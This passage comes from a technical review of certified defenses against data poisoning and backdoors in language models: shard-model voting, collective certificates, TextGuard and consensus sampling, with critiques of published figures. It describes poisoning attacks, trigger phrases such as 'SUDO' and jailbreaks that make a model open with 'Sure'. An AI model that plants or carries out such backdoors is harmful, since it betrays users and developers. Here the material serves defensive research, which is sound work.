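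Suppose these numbers for "mix bleach with ammonia" are 10, 4, 0 and 7. An attack that produces the whole phrase must control at least ten shard models to force "mix", so an attack with nine or fewer poisoned examples fails. In general, an attack must control at least as many shard models as the largest m_i to force the whole phrase.

Ghitu and Wicker instead use the smallest m_i, which is 0 here and certifies nothing. This is safe but stricter than needed to rule out the phrase, because it tests whether an attacker could force any single word of the phrase once the words before it were already in place.

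The choice between the smallest and largest number matters because language models tend to continue text in the direction it has begun. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) describes how models trained to refuse can comply once the text departs from the usual refusal openings. An ensemble may therefore strongly resist producing the first word of a dangerous sentence but offer no resistance to the fifth. Taking the largest number preserves the protection at the start, which taking the smallest would discard.

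Both calculations assume that the phrase comes directly after the prompt. In Ghitu and Wicker's example, the dangerous words come after "To sanitize the counter-top you should". Proving that "mix" cannot be the first word does not prove that it cannot be the seventh or eighth. To rule out the phrase anywhere in an answer, the developer would have to repeat the check after every text that a poisoned ensemble could write before it, and the number of such texts grows exponentially with their length.

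### Voting on phrases instead of tokens

Ghitu and Wicker also let each shard model generate several tokens on its own before the ensemble votes, which reduces the number of voting rounds. Each distinct phrase then counts as one option, and the formulas for stability and validity stay the same.

As with whole answers, differences in wording can split the vote. If 20 shard models refuse in 20 different ways, an attacker only has to make two of them write the same harmful phrase. That phrase then wins with two votes, since each remaining refusal has one. The certificate against that phrase therefore covers only one poisoned example, even though every model refused before the attack.

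Voting on tokens helps the models converge on one wording. Suppose eight of 20 models write "I cannot help with that", seven write "I cannot assist with that" and five begin with "Sorry". In a phrase vote, the leader is one vote ahead and the radius is 0. In a token vote, "I" wins by 15 to 5. The five models that began with "Sorry" must then continue from "I", and if they produce "cannot" and then "help", the vote between "help" and "assist" is 13 to 7. If all 20 agree on the remaining words, the opening has a radius of 3.

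Phrase voting can also give the larger radius. If ten models write "I cannot help with that", five write "Sorry, I can't help" and five write "Sorry, that is unsafe", the first-token vote is tied at ten each and has a radius of 0. The phrase vote is 10 to 5 and has a radius of 2, because the models that begin with "Sorry" split their votes between two phrases. Ghitu and Wicker describe phrase certificates as tighter in one passage and as potentially looser in another, and either can happen. They suggest phrases of 5 to 20 tokens as a compromise, since a vote on complete answers would spread the votes too thinly.

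### One poisoned data set against many prompts

An attacker poisons the data once, so the same shards are poisoned for every prompt, but certifying each prompt separately allows for a different set each time. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, used the fact that the set is fixed to certify a batch of predictions together. For a given attack size b, they consider every choice of b shards and count the predictions that an attacker controlling those shards' votes could change. The batch size minus the largest such count is the number of predictions guaranteed to survive.

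Ooi's 2025 thesis, *Improved Ensemble-Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning*, illustrates the gain with three models that classify three images. Each image's label wins by two votes to one, so one poisoned model can overturn any of the three results, and separate certificates guarantee none of them. But each model is in the majority on only two images, so at least one image keeps its label whichever model the attacker poisons.

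The gains on real images are worth having because they require no additional training. Chen and colleagues tested 50 networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at an attack size of 5. Certifying each image separately guaranteed 7,268 predictions. Finding the worst attack on the whole set is computationally hard, and the solver ran out of time, but its best bound guaranteed 7,428. Splitting the images into small groups and adding up the worst count for each group raised the guarantee to 7,854. With one image per group, this method is the same as certifying each image separately. On the same image set, with 50 networks and an attack size of 10, Ooi increased the share of images correctly classified and certified from 46.3% to 54.3%, using the basic vote in batches of 400. That is slightly more than Finite Aggregation and Run-Off Election achieved together in the earlier comparison.

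If the solver stops early, the developer has to use the solver's upper bound on the number of changed predictions, because there may be an attack that changes more predictions than the best one found so far.

Ghitu and Wicker adapt the method to validity, counting a prompt as lost when the harmful target wins. Their programme maximises the share of prompts on which the attack succeeds, but their printed theorem wrongly gives this maximum as the share of prompts that stay safe. An attacker who controlled every shard could change every answer, so the maximum would be 100%, and according to the theorem every prompt would be safe. The correct guarantee is one minus the maximum. Chen and colleagues use the same subtraction, and Ooi calls the equivalent maximum the worst-case error.

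The printed programme has a second fault. Its conditions let the attacker use only the shard models that already vote for the target, but the accompanying proof excludes exactly those models because changing their votes gains the attacker nothing. As with the formula for single tokens, the code may be right, but a developer should not implement the programme as printed.

A collective certificate guarantees that poisoning leaves the outcome unchanged for at least a certain number of prompts in a set, but it doesn't identify which ones. If it shows that at least 90 of 100 refusals survive, an attacker who targets one particular request may still be able to change the response to it. The certificate is therefore better suited to a claim about an ensemble's refusal rate on a test set than to a claim about its answer to a single user.

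The same counting can strengthen the bound for a harmful phrase. For example, suppose an attacker wants to force a three-token phrase from three shard models, A, B and C. The attacker must control A or B to force the first token, A or C to force the second, and B or C to force the third. One model is enough for each token, so the largest m_i is 1. But no single model is enough for all three tokens, so the attacker must control two to force the whole phrase.

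Ghitu and Wicker apply the idea to conversations. If a user responds to dangerous advice by asking "Are you sure?", the attack succeeds only if the ensemble confirms the advice, so the models trained on poisoned shards have to win both votes. The developer should calculate the second vote on a conversation that already contains the harmful answer, because the ensemble would receive that conversation if the attack won the first vote. If the clean models tend to confirm earlier answers attributed to them, the follow-up question adds little protection.

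### Harmful answers that nobody listed

A validity certificate covers only the strings that the developer checked. An ensemble certified against "mix bleach with ammonia" might still write "combine ammonia and bleach", give the same advice in German or misspell a word. A dangerous instruction with four possible wordings in each of five places has 1,024 versions. A certificate for a list of versions is only as strong as its weakest entry, because the attacker needs the ensemble to write just one of them.

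A list of wrong outputs works well when it can be complete. An agent that chooses among 150 tools has 149 wrong choices, and the developer can certify against all of them. Validity against every other option is the same as stability, so the certificate can be computed from the winning tool's vote lead over the runner-up.

For the opening of a response, the developer can instead list the acceptable tokens. The unlisted token with the most votes is the easiest to force, so one calculation covers every unlisted token. If "Sorry" and "I" are acceptable in the earlier example, the strongest unlisted token is "Sure". No attack of up to five examples can then make an unlisted token win, provided that ties go to an acceptable token. This guarantee is much broader than one against "Sure" alone and takes no more computation.

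It still doesn't guarantee a refusal, because "I" can begin "I can help with that". Suppose that, after "I", 12 of the 20 shard models vote for "cannot" and eight for "can". Changing three votes makes "can" win by 11 to 9. At least three of the 12 models that chose "cannot" had not voted for "I" in the first round, so the attacker can use the same three to make "I" win that round too. Three poisoned examples could therefore produce "I can", even though forcing "Sure" takes six.

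### What the first token can and cannot guarantee

Ghitu and Wicker still have good reason to measure the first token separately. They point out that modern jailbreaks succeed by getting a model to begin with something like "Sure, I can help" instead of "Sorry, I cannot help". They therefore report the share of test prompts on which no attack of a given size could change the first token, and the share on which none could turn it into a chosen harmful token.

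Research on refusal training supports this focus. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) gives three reasons why safety training mostly affects the start of an answer. People usually put a refusal first, so the training examples do too. Training methods penalise large departures from the original model, which favours changing only a few tokens. Each token also depends on the ones before it, so a small change at the start can redirect the whole answer. As a result, the first few tokens largely determine whether the rest of the answer to a harmful request is safe.

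*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) makes a similar case about fine-tuning. It compares an aligned model with its base model on harmful questions to find the tokens on which their confidence differs most. It then constrains those tokens during fine-tuning to preserve refusals. If safety depends on a few tokens, certifying them can protect much of the behaviour an attacker wants to remove. Real poisoning attacks also target these tokens, as Tan and colleagues did with their one-word answer "Sure".

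The same attack also shows the limit of measuring one word, because GPT-3.5 usually stopped after it. The opposite failure, in which an answer begins with "Sorry" but goes on to give the harmful instructions, is more dangerous. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* argues that refusal training leaves late positions largely unchanged, so an attack can start a harmful continuation in the middle of an answer. Ghitu and Wicker accept that first-token robustness is necessary but not sufficient, and they also measure how many tokens from the start they can certify.

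How much the first token matters also depends on how the developer trained the model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much training reduced the log-probability of each token in unsafe answers. The average reduction between positions 20 and 100 was 3.3 with baseline training and 9.0 with a staged method. Because the staged method makes a harmful continuation less likely well after the opening, the first token is a less complete measure of the model's safety.

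In other designs, the safety decision comes later. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment of the request and then a decision, which controls the answer that follows. The trained model differs from an unaligned one throughout the assessment, and most near the decision. For such a model, the developer should certify the decision token. If the ensemble votes on each token of the assessment, the decision's stability radius can be no larger than the smallest radius of any earlier vote, which may be small because an assessment may contain dozens of close votes between harmless words. It is better to use a form of the refusal gate in which each shard model writes its own assessment and acts as its own judge, and the ensemble votes only on the decisions.

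## What the published experiments on language models show

Ghitu and Wicker tested their certificates on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, far smaller than most commercial assistants. One ensemble chose which software tools to call, and others wrote free text after preference training. Ghitu and Wicker also poisoned the preference data to test how well the ensembles resisted a real attack. The tool-calling result is the strongest, because the certified radius was large and fine-tuning had clearly improved the models.

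### Tool calls with 500 shards

Ghitu and Wicker kept 50,000 examples covering the 150 most common tools in Toucan, a public tool-calling dataset, and split these examples into 500 shards of 100. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, an open assistant model with about a billion parameters, on each shard using low-rank adapters. One version adapted every layer, and the other adapted only the last three.

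| Version | Correct tool chosen | Median radius as reported |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 40% | none |
| Last three layers | 54% | 163 |
| All layers | 67% | 249 |

These figures count the changes an attack needs, so 249 means a certified radius of 248, just below the maximum of 250. That radius covers 248 inserted examples, about 0.5% of the data, or 124 altered examples, 0.25%. It exceeds every attack size in the earlier table except that of the hidden tool call.

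If the code contains the error in the printed formula, the two medians are not equally reliable. For a wrong tool with no votes, the formula is accurate to within one vote, and it gives 249 only if at least 497 models chose the winning tool. With 150 tools, at least one wrong tool almost always has no votes. So if Ghitu and Wicker took the smallest result over all the wrong tools, as the guarantee requires, the median of 249 means that the models were nearly unanimous. The median of 163 is less reliable. If 300 models chose one tool and 200 chose another, the formula's smallest result would be 167, although changing 51 votes would be enough to change the winner.

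Some of the agreement must come from training. Accuracy rose by 27 percentage points, so fine-tuning changed the chosen tool on at least 27% of the test prompts. The three-layer version also suggests this, because its models agreed less. Adapting fewer layers should keep the models closer to their common starting point, so they should have agreed more if they had mostly inherited their agreement from it.

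The starting model must still have contributed a lot, because each shard had 100 examples for 150 tools. If each example called one tool, every shard lacked at least 50 tools, and its model had to choose those without fine-tuning examples of them. Fine-tuning probably taught a general skill, such as matching a request to a tool and writing the call in the right format. Ghitu and Wicker don't report the radius separately for prompts where fine-tuning changed the model's choice of tool, so it is unclear how much of the agreement came from fine-tuning.

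The certificates also cover wrong tool calls. The ensemble chose the wrong tool on 33% of prompts, and a radius of 248 on one of those proves only that a small poisoning attack didn't cause the mistake. Levine and Feizi count an image prediction only if it is both correct and certified, but Ghitu and Wicker report accuracy and radius separately. At least half the prompts had a radius at or above the median and 67% had the right tool, so the share with both could be anywhere between 17% and 67%.

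The experiment also doesn't compare the ensemble with one model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples. It shows that a vote among 500 models can beat the starting model, but not how much splitting the data reduced accuracy.

### Preference training with 20 shards

The free-text experiments used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human judgments between pairs of assistant answers, split into 20 shards. Separate copies of OLMo-1B, Gemma2-2B and Qwen1.5-4B were trained on each shard with direct preference optimisation. The 20 copies of each model then wrote answers together by voting on every token.

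The table shows how often the first token was stable at attack sizes 1, 5 and 9, and how many tokens, counting from the start of an answer, had a stability certificate on average. The collective method certifies batches of 100 prompts together.

| Model | Method | First token, size 1 | Size 5 | Size 9 | Certified tokens, size 1 | Size 5 | Size 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Basic vote | 94.6% | 70.2% | 45.5% | 6.14 | 1.44 | 0.50 |
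| OLMo-1B | Run-off | 100% | 96.3% | 62.0% | 8.09 | 3.65 | 0.80 |
| OLMo-1B | Collective | 95.1% | 71.6% | 46.3% | 7.28 | 1.83 | 0.51 |
| Gemma2-2B | Basic vote | 86.3% | 45.2% | 9.6% | 5.75 | 1.26 | 0.25 |
| Gemma2-2B | Run-off | 100% | 90.6% | 42.4% | 8.31 | 3.18 | 0.78 |
| Gemma2-2B | Collective | 88.4% | 54.4% | 9.4% | 6.95 | 1.64 | 0.25 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Basic vote | 91.8% | 67.4% | 22.5% | 6.30 | 2.08 | 0.45 |
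| Qwen1.5-4B | Run-off | 100% | 94.8% | 53.9% | 7.96 | 4.52 | 1.30 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Collective | 93.0% | 70.0% | 22.1% | 7.49 | 2.45 | 0.44 |

With 20 shards, a radius of 9 requires a lead of at least 18 votes, so at least 19 models must vote for the same token. This happened on nearly half the prompts for OLMo but only a tenth for Gemma. At size 5, the basic vote certified only one or two tokens on average, about the length of "I cannot".

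The run-off helped much more here than on images, probably because the models' first choices were spread over several openings and the second round concentrated those votes on one of the two leaders. Its 100% at size 1 is surprising, because a vote split evenly between just two tokens stays tied in a second round, and one poisoned example can still change the result. The 100% implies that no test prompt produced such a tie for any of the three models.

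The collective method improved on the basic vote by up to 9 points at sizes 1 and 5 but by almost nothing at size 9, where it did slightly worse for Gemma and Qwen. An exact collective certificate cannot be weaker than separate certificates for the same prompts, so the prompts may have differed or the solver may have stopped early.

Ghitu and Wicker conclude from their certificates that supervised fine-tuning is substantially more secure than preference training. But their experiments don't isolate the effect of the training method, because the supervised ensemble had 500 shards and chose from a fixed list, while the preference-trained ensembles had 20 shards and wrote free text.

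### Doubts about the validity figures

The validity experiments used the helpful but possibly unsafe answer in each pair as the target. They gave the ensemble the target's opening words and tested whether an attack could force it to produce the target's next word.

| Model | Method | First token, size 1 | Size 5 | Size 9 | Certified length in tokens, size 1 | Size 5 | Size 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
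| OLMo-1B | Individual | 100% | 99.1% | 54.8% | 20.8 | 19.3 | 9.2 |
| OLMo-1B | Collective | 100% | 100% | 99.0% | 26.1 | 25.0 | 22.9 |
| Gemma2-2B | Individual | 100% | 98.5% | 26.2% | 20.5 | 18.5 | 8.2 |
| Gemma2-2B | Collective | 100% | 100% | 95.5% | 25.6 | 24.3 | 21.5 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Individual | 100% | 95.6% | 38.6% | 25.4 | 21.8 | 8.6 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Collective | 100% | 100% | 92.6% | 26.6 | 24.9 | 21.2 |

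The figures at small attack sizes look too high. A target token can pass at size 1 only if the ensemble would not choose it without an attack. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) describes the pairs in HH-RLHF as answers ranked for helpfulness or harmlessness, so many of the targets are probably ordinary replies. Some would presumably begin with the same word as the ensemble's answer, such as "I", yet every prompt passed. The faulty formula could produce this result, because if all 20 models chose the target, it would give a radius of at least 10 instead of the correct value of 0.

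The certified lengths raise the same doubt. A language model would normally predict several of the tokens in a 20-token passage of fluent text by itself. The printed definition may also exaggerate the length, because it uses the last position at which an attack fails, even if an attack could have succeeded at an earlier one. The stability table is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the faulty formula.

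Even a correct collective figure would not guarantee anything about a particular prompt. For Gemma at size 9, the collective figure of 95.5% means that no single attack could force the target on more than 4.5% of the prompts. The individual figure of 26.2% means that each of the other 73.8% of prompts might be vulnerable to an attack aimed at it alone.

These two figures also can't both be exact if they concern the same prompts. Among prompts that nine changed votes can overturn, the hardest to overturn are those where 17 models choose the leading token and none chooses the target. The attack then works only if all nine poisoned shards belong to those 17 models, which is true for 14.5% of the possible choices of nine shards. A random choice would therefore break, on average, at least 14.5% of the 73.8% of prompts that can be overturned, or 10.7% of all prompts. The worst choice breaks at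 least as many, so the collective guarantee could not exceed 89.3%. The same calculation gives ceilings of 93.5% for OLMo and 91.1% for Qwen, both below the reported figures.

One possible cause is the printed programme's second fault, which makes attacks look weaker than they are. Another is that the printed formula rounds down, which makes the individual figures too cautious by one vote. Rerunning the corrected calculation on the saved votes would settle the question without new training.

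### What a radius of 9 covers

According to Fu and colleagues, the HH-RLHF training set has 160,800 pairs. If Ghitu and Wicker used all of it, nine inserted pairs would be 0.0056% of the data. Certifying against an attacker who inserts 1% of the data would take at least 3,216 shards, each with about 50 pairs.

A radius of 9 covers the three smallest attacks tabulated earlier, which used 2, 5 and 9 poisoned examples. Those attacks used supervised fine-tuning on about a thousand examples or fewer, so they are only a rough guide to preference training on a large dataset. *PoisonForge* (2026) is a benchmark of attacks that have no trigger and alter a model's output on one chosen task. It uses 10 inserted examples (about 1% of its training set) as a representative attack size, which is one more than a radius of 9 covers.

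Nine poisoned pairs would probably achieve almost nothing with the attack that Fu and colleagues used. They rewrote preferred answers to mention a brand or political topic, and appended the phrase "What do you think?" to the prompts as a trigger. When they varied the poisoned share r of the data from 0.01% to 5%, mentions of Tesla by Llama-3-8B followed

ln f = 143.37r − 7.41

where f is the share of answers that mention Tesla. Without poison, the formula gives about 0.06%, and nine poisoned pairs raise that by less than a hundredth of its value. Fu and colleagues take the relation as a sign that even minimal poisoning can substantially change behaviour, but for very small shares their own formula implies the opposite. It describes randomly chosen examples, and carefully selected ones might do more.

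### An attack on a tenth of the preference data

Ghitu and Wicker then used this attack on about 10% of the preference data and compared a single model trained on all the data with the 20-shard ensemble. They measured the attack's success as the share of triggered answers that mention the chosen topic, minus the same share for a model trained on clean data. The table shows four of their twelve combinations of model and topic, at two temperatures. A higher temperature makes the choice of words more random.

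| Model and topic | One model, temperature 0.25 | Ensemble | One model, temperature 0.8 | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, Tesla | 34.2% | 2.75% | 48.9% | 5.73% |
| OLMo-1B, Trump | 35.7% | 1.49% | 47.0% | 1.86% |
| Gemma2-2B, Tesla | 10.9% | 0.52% | 13.3% | 1.11% |
| Qwen1.5-4B, immigration | 33.6% | 3.72% | 40.5% | 2.90% |

The ensemble did better in all 24 comparisons, and its worst result was 5.73%. On prompts without the trigger, the results were mixed. At the higher temperature, poisoning changed the single OLMo model's rate of mentioning Tesla by 26 percentage points and the ensemble's by about 6. With Qwen, poisoning changed the ensemble's answers slightly more than the single model's for every topic, though never by more than 2.3 points.

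The certificate cannot explain this. If the researchers used the full dataset, 10% is about 16,000 pairs, or roughly 800 in each shard. The attacker therefore reached every shard, but the proof only covers attacks that reach at most 10.

Voting may still have helped. If the poisoned models voted to mention Tesla at different points in a sentence, most of the other models would have outvoted them each time. Another possible explanation is that the shard models learned less of everything, including the backdoor, because their training was shorter. Ghitu and Wicker trained the single model for 5,000 steps and each shard model for 250, to keep the total computation equal. With OLMo's batches of 80 pairs, the single model processed about 40,000 poisoned pairs, counting repeats, and each shard model about 2,000. Both schedules also began with 100 warm-up steps at a reduced learning rate, which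 took up 2% of the single model's training but 40% of each shard model's.

Training settings can change this attack's success considerably. Fu and colleagues poisoned 3% of the data and raised the share of Qwen1.5-4B's answers that mentioned Tesla by 58.9 percentage points. Ghitu and Wicker's single Qwen model reached only 31.1 points with 10% poisoned. Among other differences, Fu and colleagues used a learning rate six times as high.

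Two missing measurements would help separate the explanations: the attack's success rate on each shard model before the vote, and its success rate on a single model trained for 250 steps on the full data. If the shard models' rate was already about 5%, voting added little. It would also help to know whether the ensemble learned the intended preferences as well as the single model did, because a model that barely changes during training is hard to poison.

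The attack was also far from the strongest available. Fu and colleagues found that, on Llama-3-8B, changing the trigger from "What do you think?" to "SUDO" raised the attack's success rate on Tesla from 5.6% to 96.6%. Poisoning an earlier round of supervised fine-tuning instead of the preference data raised the average success rate across the four topics from 42.5% to 95.3%. The test therefore shows that one ensemble resisted a moderately strong attack well outside its certified radius, but not that ensembles generally resist attacks of that size.

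### Certified classifiers with fixed labels

Researchers have also certified text classifiers, whose fixed labels avoid the problem of different wordings. *TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) compared the basic vote with a method that splits words instead of examples. A hash assigns each word to the same group wherever it appears, both in the training texts and in the text to be classified. Each model receives only the words in its group, and the models vote on the label. A one-word trigger can therefore affect only one model, however many training examples contain it.

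The experiments used BERT, an older model with about 110 million parameters, with 1% of the training data poisoned using a one-word trigger. The table gives the share of texts that were both correctly classified and certified.

| Task | Training texts | Basic vote | TextGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative review | 6,920 | 0% | 39.0% |
| Toxic or normal text | 5,823 | 12.4% | 62.3% |
| News topic | 108,000 | 0% | 75.9% |

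The basic vote did badly because the attacks were large for the amount of data. On the toxicity task, 1% of the data is 58 examples, so a certificate needs at least 116 shards of about 50 texts each. Ghitu and Wicker's tool-calling ensemble would also have certified nothing at that rate, since 1% of its data is 500 examples and its maximum radius is 250.

With seven groups on the toxicity task, TextGuard's vote classified 82.9% of texts correctly, compared with about 95% for one ordinary model, because each voter received only fragments of a sentence. When the attacker kept the labels correct, the certified share of texts was 64.2% for a one-word trigger, 40.0% for two words and 15.3% for three. If the attacker also changes labels, the guarantee doesn't cover damage from the wrong labels themselves, because its baseline is a model trained on data with those labels but no trigger. Pei and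 colleagues found that accuracy fell from 76% to 39% as the share of changed labels rose from 10% to 30%.

*Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2025) addresses backdoors already present in the starting model, which a shard vote cannot cover. The method searches the input for passages that may contain a trigger, randomly edits those passages more than the rest, and takes a vote among 20 copies of the model with noise added to their weights. The radius, which is the share of the input's tokens that a trigger may change, averaged 34.9% on film reviews and 29.2% on news, compared with 27.5% and 21.7% for TextGuard.

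This guarantee assumes that the noisy models give the same answer as an unpoisoned model on inputs without a trigger. The shard vote does not need this assumption, and the developer cannot check it without a clean model for comparison. Backdoors also still worked fairly often in practice. With Llama-3-8B, the strongest attack succeeded on 24% to 27% of triggered texts across the three tasks.

### Tests on larger models

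In July 2026, Narang and colleagues tested the general idea on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, using their rules for combining models trained on different sources. In one test, two sources both taught a model to end its answers with a joke, but one also taught it to begin with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". The aim was to keep the jokes and remove the opening words. Across their experiments, combining the models suppressed unwanted behaviour while keeping the behaviour the sources had in common.

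These results suggest that agreement between separately tuned models remains useful at a larger scale, but they don't include a certificate. Narang and colleagues argue that a limit on the number of poisoned examples does not fit their setting, because a malicious source can corrupt everything it supplies.

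## Returning only answers that many shard models would have given

A validity certificate covers only the harmful strings that the developer thought to check. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposed a method that needs no such list. It returns an answer only if enough of the models were fairly likely to write it, and otherwise abstains by returning nothing or a fixed refusal. The guarantee limits the probability of a harmful answer, whatever the developer counts as harmful.

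### The algorithm and its guarantee

Suppose that at least g of S models are safe, but the developer doesn't know which. For each prompt, consensus sampling works as follows:

1. Pick one of the S models at random and let it write a complete answer.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the S models gives to that answer, by multiplying its probabilities for the successive tokens.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the g smallest of these values divided by the average of all S.
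4. After a rejection, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

When g = 2 and three models assign an answer probabilities of 10%, 9% and 8%, the answer has a 94% chance of acceptance. If one model assigns it 60% and the other two assign it 0.1% each, the chance is 0.5%.

Call a model's probability of writing a harmful answer to a given prompt its risk. The theorem is that the algorithm's risk is at most R times the average risk of the g safest models. The proof is short:

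1. The chance of drawing a particular answer in one round is the average of its S probabilities. Multiplying by the chance of acceptance cancels that average and leaves the average of the g smallest.
2. The average of the g smallest probabilities is no larger than the average over any other g models, including the g safest.
3. Adding up over all harmful answers, one round returns a harmful answer with a probability no greater than the average risk of the g safest models.
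4. There are at most R rounds, so the total is at most R times as large.

The proof works for any set of harmful answers, so nobody has to write the set down or be able to recognise its members. It therefore covers harms that a judge would miss, such as a security flaw hidden in long code.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that the unsafe models have no more influence than someone who sees R answers drawn from the safe models and picks one of them or abstains. With R = 5, that is a choice among six outcomes, or about 2.6 bits per prompt.

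### Applying the theorem to shard models

Kalai and colleagues take the S models as given. They point out that an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than S − g of them, but they don't combine this with splitting a dataset. If each model is trained on its own shard, an attack of size b changes at most b shards, so at least S − b shard models are exactly the ones that clean training would have produced. With g = S − b, the ensemble's risk is at most R times the average risk of those clean models. Training must meet the same conditions as for a vote, including a clean starting model and a split that doesn't leak.

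The developer has to choose b in advance, whereas a vote gives a radius for each prompt afterwards. In return, the limit on risk can hold even when b is S/2 or more. With g = 1, it holds even if only one shard model is clean. But an attacker who controls at least g models can make them assign zero probability to every ordinary answer, so that the ensemble always abstains. To be sure of getting answers, the developer needs b below S/2.

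The protection can fall sharply when an attack is larger than planned. In an example with S = 20, b = 4 and g = 16, five poisoned models are certain of the same harmful answer, while the clean ones give it almost no probability. The 16 smallest probabilities include one from a poisoned model, so each round returns the harmful answer about 6% of the time. The chance of returning it can reach 28% over five rounds. With four poisoned models, that chance would be close to zero.

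### The origin in copyright protection

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) introduced the idea in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* to stop models from reproducing copyrighted works in their training data. They split the data into two parts so that each work falls into only one, and train a model on each part. The combined model gives every answer a probability proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities. If one model has memorised a novel, the other gives the novel's text almost no probability, so the combined model almost never produces it. For a work that may appear in up to m training examples, they use m + 1 shards, so at least one model was not trained on it. This corresponds to b = m and g = 1.

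One of their experiments resembles a poisoning attack. They added many copies of two pictures, totaling about 2% of the data, to the CIFAR-10 images and split the data so that each half contained only one of the two pictures. The model trained on each half reproduced the added picture in that half. A rule combining the two models rejected 3.5% of candidate images and produced neither picture in 2,000 samples. However, the pictures weren't designed to defeat the rule, as an attacker's examples would be.

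Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, shows what can go wrong without a retry limit. For a suitably bad training method, the combined model of Vyas and colleagues always returns a copyrighted work word for word when the prompt only describes the work's ideas. This can happen if one model always answers with that work and the other gives it a tiny probability. The work is then the only answer both models can give, so scaling the shared probability up to 100% makes it certain. With a limit of R rounds, consensus sampling would nearly always abstain on such a prompt.

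### Trading risk against abstention

If one round accepts an answer with probability Z, the algorithm abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R. Z depends on how much the models overlap. A group's overlap is the sum, over all possible answers, of the smallest probability that any model in the group gives to that answer. It is 1 for identical models and 0 for models with no answer in common. Kalai and colleagues prove that if g is more than half of S, Z is at least the highest overlap among any b + 1 clean models, divided by g.

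With S = 20, b = 4, g = 16 and an average clean risk of 0.1%, five rounds limit the risk to 0.5%. If the five best-matched clean models overlap by 0.5, Z is at least 0.5/16, or 3.1%, and the theorem guarantees only that the ensemble abstains at most 85% of the time. Lowering that limit to 5% takes about 94 rounds, which raises the risk bound to about 9%.

Both figures are pessimistic. If all 16 clean models jointly overlap by 0.5, at least 12 of the 16 smallest probabilities for any answer belong to clean models, so Z is at least 12/16 × 0.5, or 37.5%. The factor R also overstates the risk when there are many rounds. Kalai and colleagues show that with unlimited rounds the risk is at most the average clean risk divided by Z. The last column combines this bound with the exact abstention rate.

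| Models that overlap by 0.5 | Z at least | R | Abstention at most | Risk at most, from R alone | Risk at most, using Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best-matched 5 | 3.1% | 5 | 85% | 0.5% | 0.47% |
| The best-matched 5 | 3.1% | 94 | 5% | 9.4% | 3.0% |
| All 16 clean models | 37.5% | 5 | 9.5% | 0.5% | 0.24% |
| All 16 clean models | 37.5% | 7 | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.26% |

Lowering R doesn't make the returned answers safer. In the first row, the ensemble may answer only 15% of the time, and up to 3.2% of those answers could be harmful. The overall risk is low mainly because the ensemble rarely answers. A larger Z does make an answer safer, and the developer can estimate Z for any prompt by drawing many answers and averaging their chances of acceptance, without knowing which models are clean.

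### Why overlap shrinks as answers get longer

Small differences between models compound over a long text. Vyas and colleagues trained two 350-million-parameter language models on separate parts of a web dataset. The models differed by an average of 0.228 bits per token, which corresponds to an overlap of roughly 85% on each token. Multiplied over 100 tokens, the overlap falls to about one in seven million. Two 125-million-parameter models differed by 0.508 bits per token, or about 70% overlap.

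Multiplying the overlaps at each choice gives only a lower bound on the overlap of whole answers. Suppose two models choose between the same two phrasings ten times, and one picks the first phrasing 60% of the time while the other picks it 40% of the time. They overlap by 80% on each choice, and 0.8 to the tenth power is about 11%. Their real overlap on the whole sequence is 53%, because many sequences mix the two phrasings and are about equally likely under both models. Kalai and colleagues add that a good model tends to continue a text's existing punctuation style, so an early difference need not keep growing. They still call low overlap a crucial limitation, even among harmless models.

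Yes/no decisions avoid the problem. If every shard model is certain of its one-word decision, an option with n votes has a (n − b)/g chance of being returned in each round, and no chance if n is b or less. With 17 models refusing, 3 complying and b = 4, the ensemble never complies, because that would take more than four votes. Each round has an 81% chance of returning a refusal, so the chance of abstaining after five rounds is 0.02%.

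Short factual answers fall in between. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) asked four models from different families to solve problems directly. All four gave the same answer to 93.5% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, 53% of those in OlympiadBench and a third of those in the AIME 2024 competition. On two harder question sets, unanimous answers were correct only 77% of the time (GPQA) and 70% of the time (MMLU-Pro).

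Shard models should overlap more than unrelated models, since fine-tuning on a small shard moves each of them only slightly from the same starting model. Vyas and colleagues made their image models more alike by using the same random noise to train each one, which is safe because the noise doesn't depend on the data. But some of this overlap, like agreement in a vote, may only mean that the models learned little from their shards.

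The evidence on long answers is indirect but discouraging. When Ghitu and Wicker had shard models vote on tokens, even the best method certified only about eight tokens of free text on average, which suggests that preference-tuned shard models soon diverge in their wording.

### Ways to get more overlap

Kalai and colleagues suggest having the large models write short hints for a small trusted model, which then writes the answer. In a shard ensemble, the starting model could write the answer from the hint. The shard models would have to agree only on a hint of a few words, but the answer could use only as much of the fine-tuning as fits in the hint.

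They also suggest multiplying each answer's chance of acceptance by 2^L, capped at 100%. With L = 3, the algorithm accepts up to eight times as often, but the risk bound is also eight times as high, rising from 0.5% to 4% in the example with five rounds. They argue that an attacker who doesn't know what the clean models would write may be unable to exploit the higher chance of acceptance. That is plausible, but the 0.5% bound is no longer proven.

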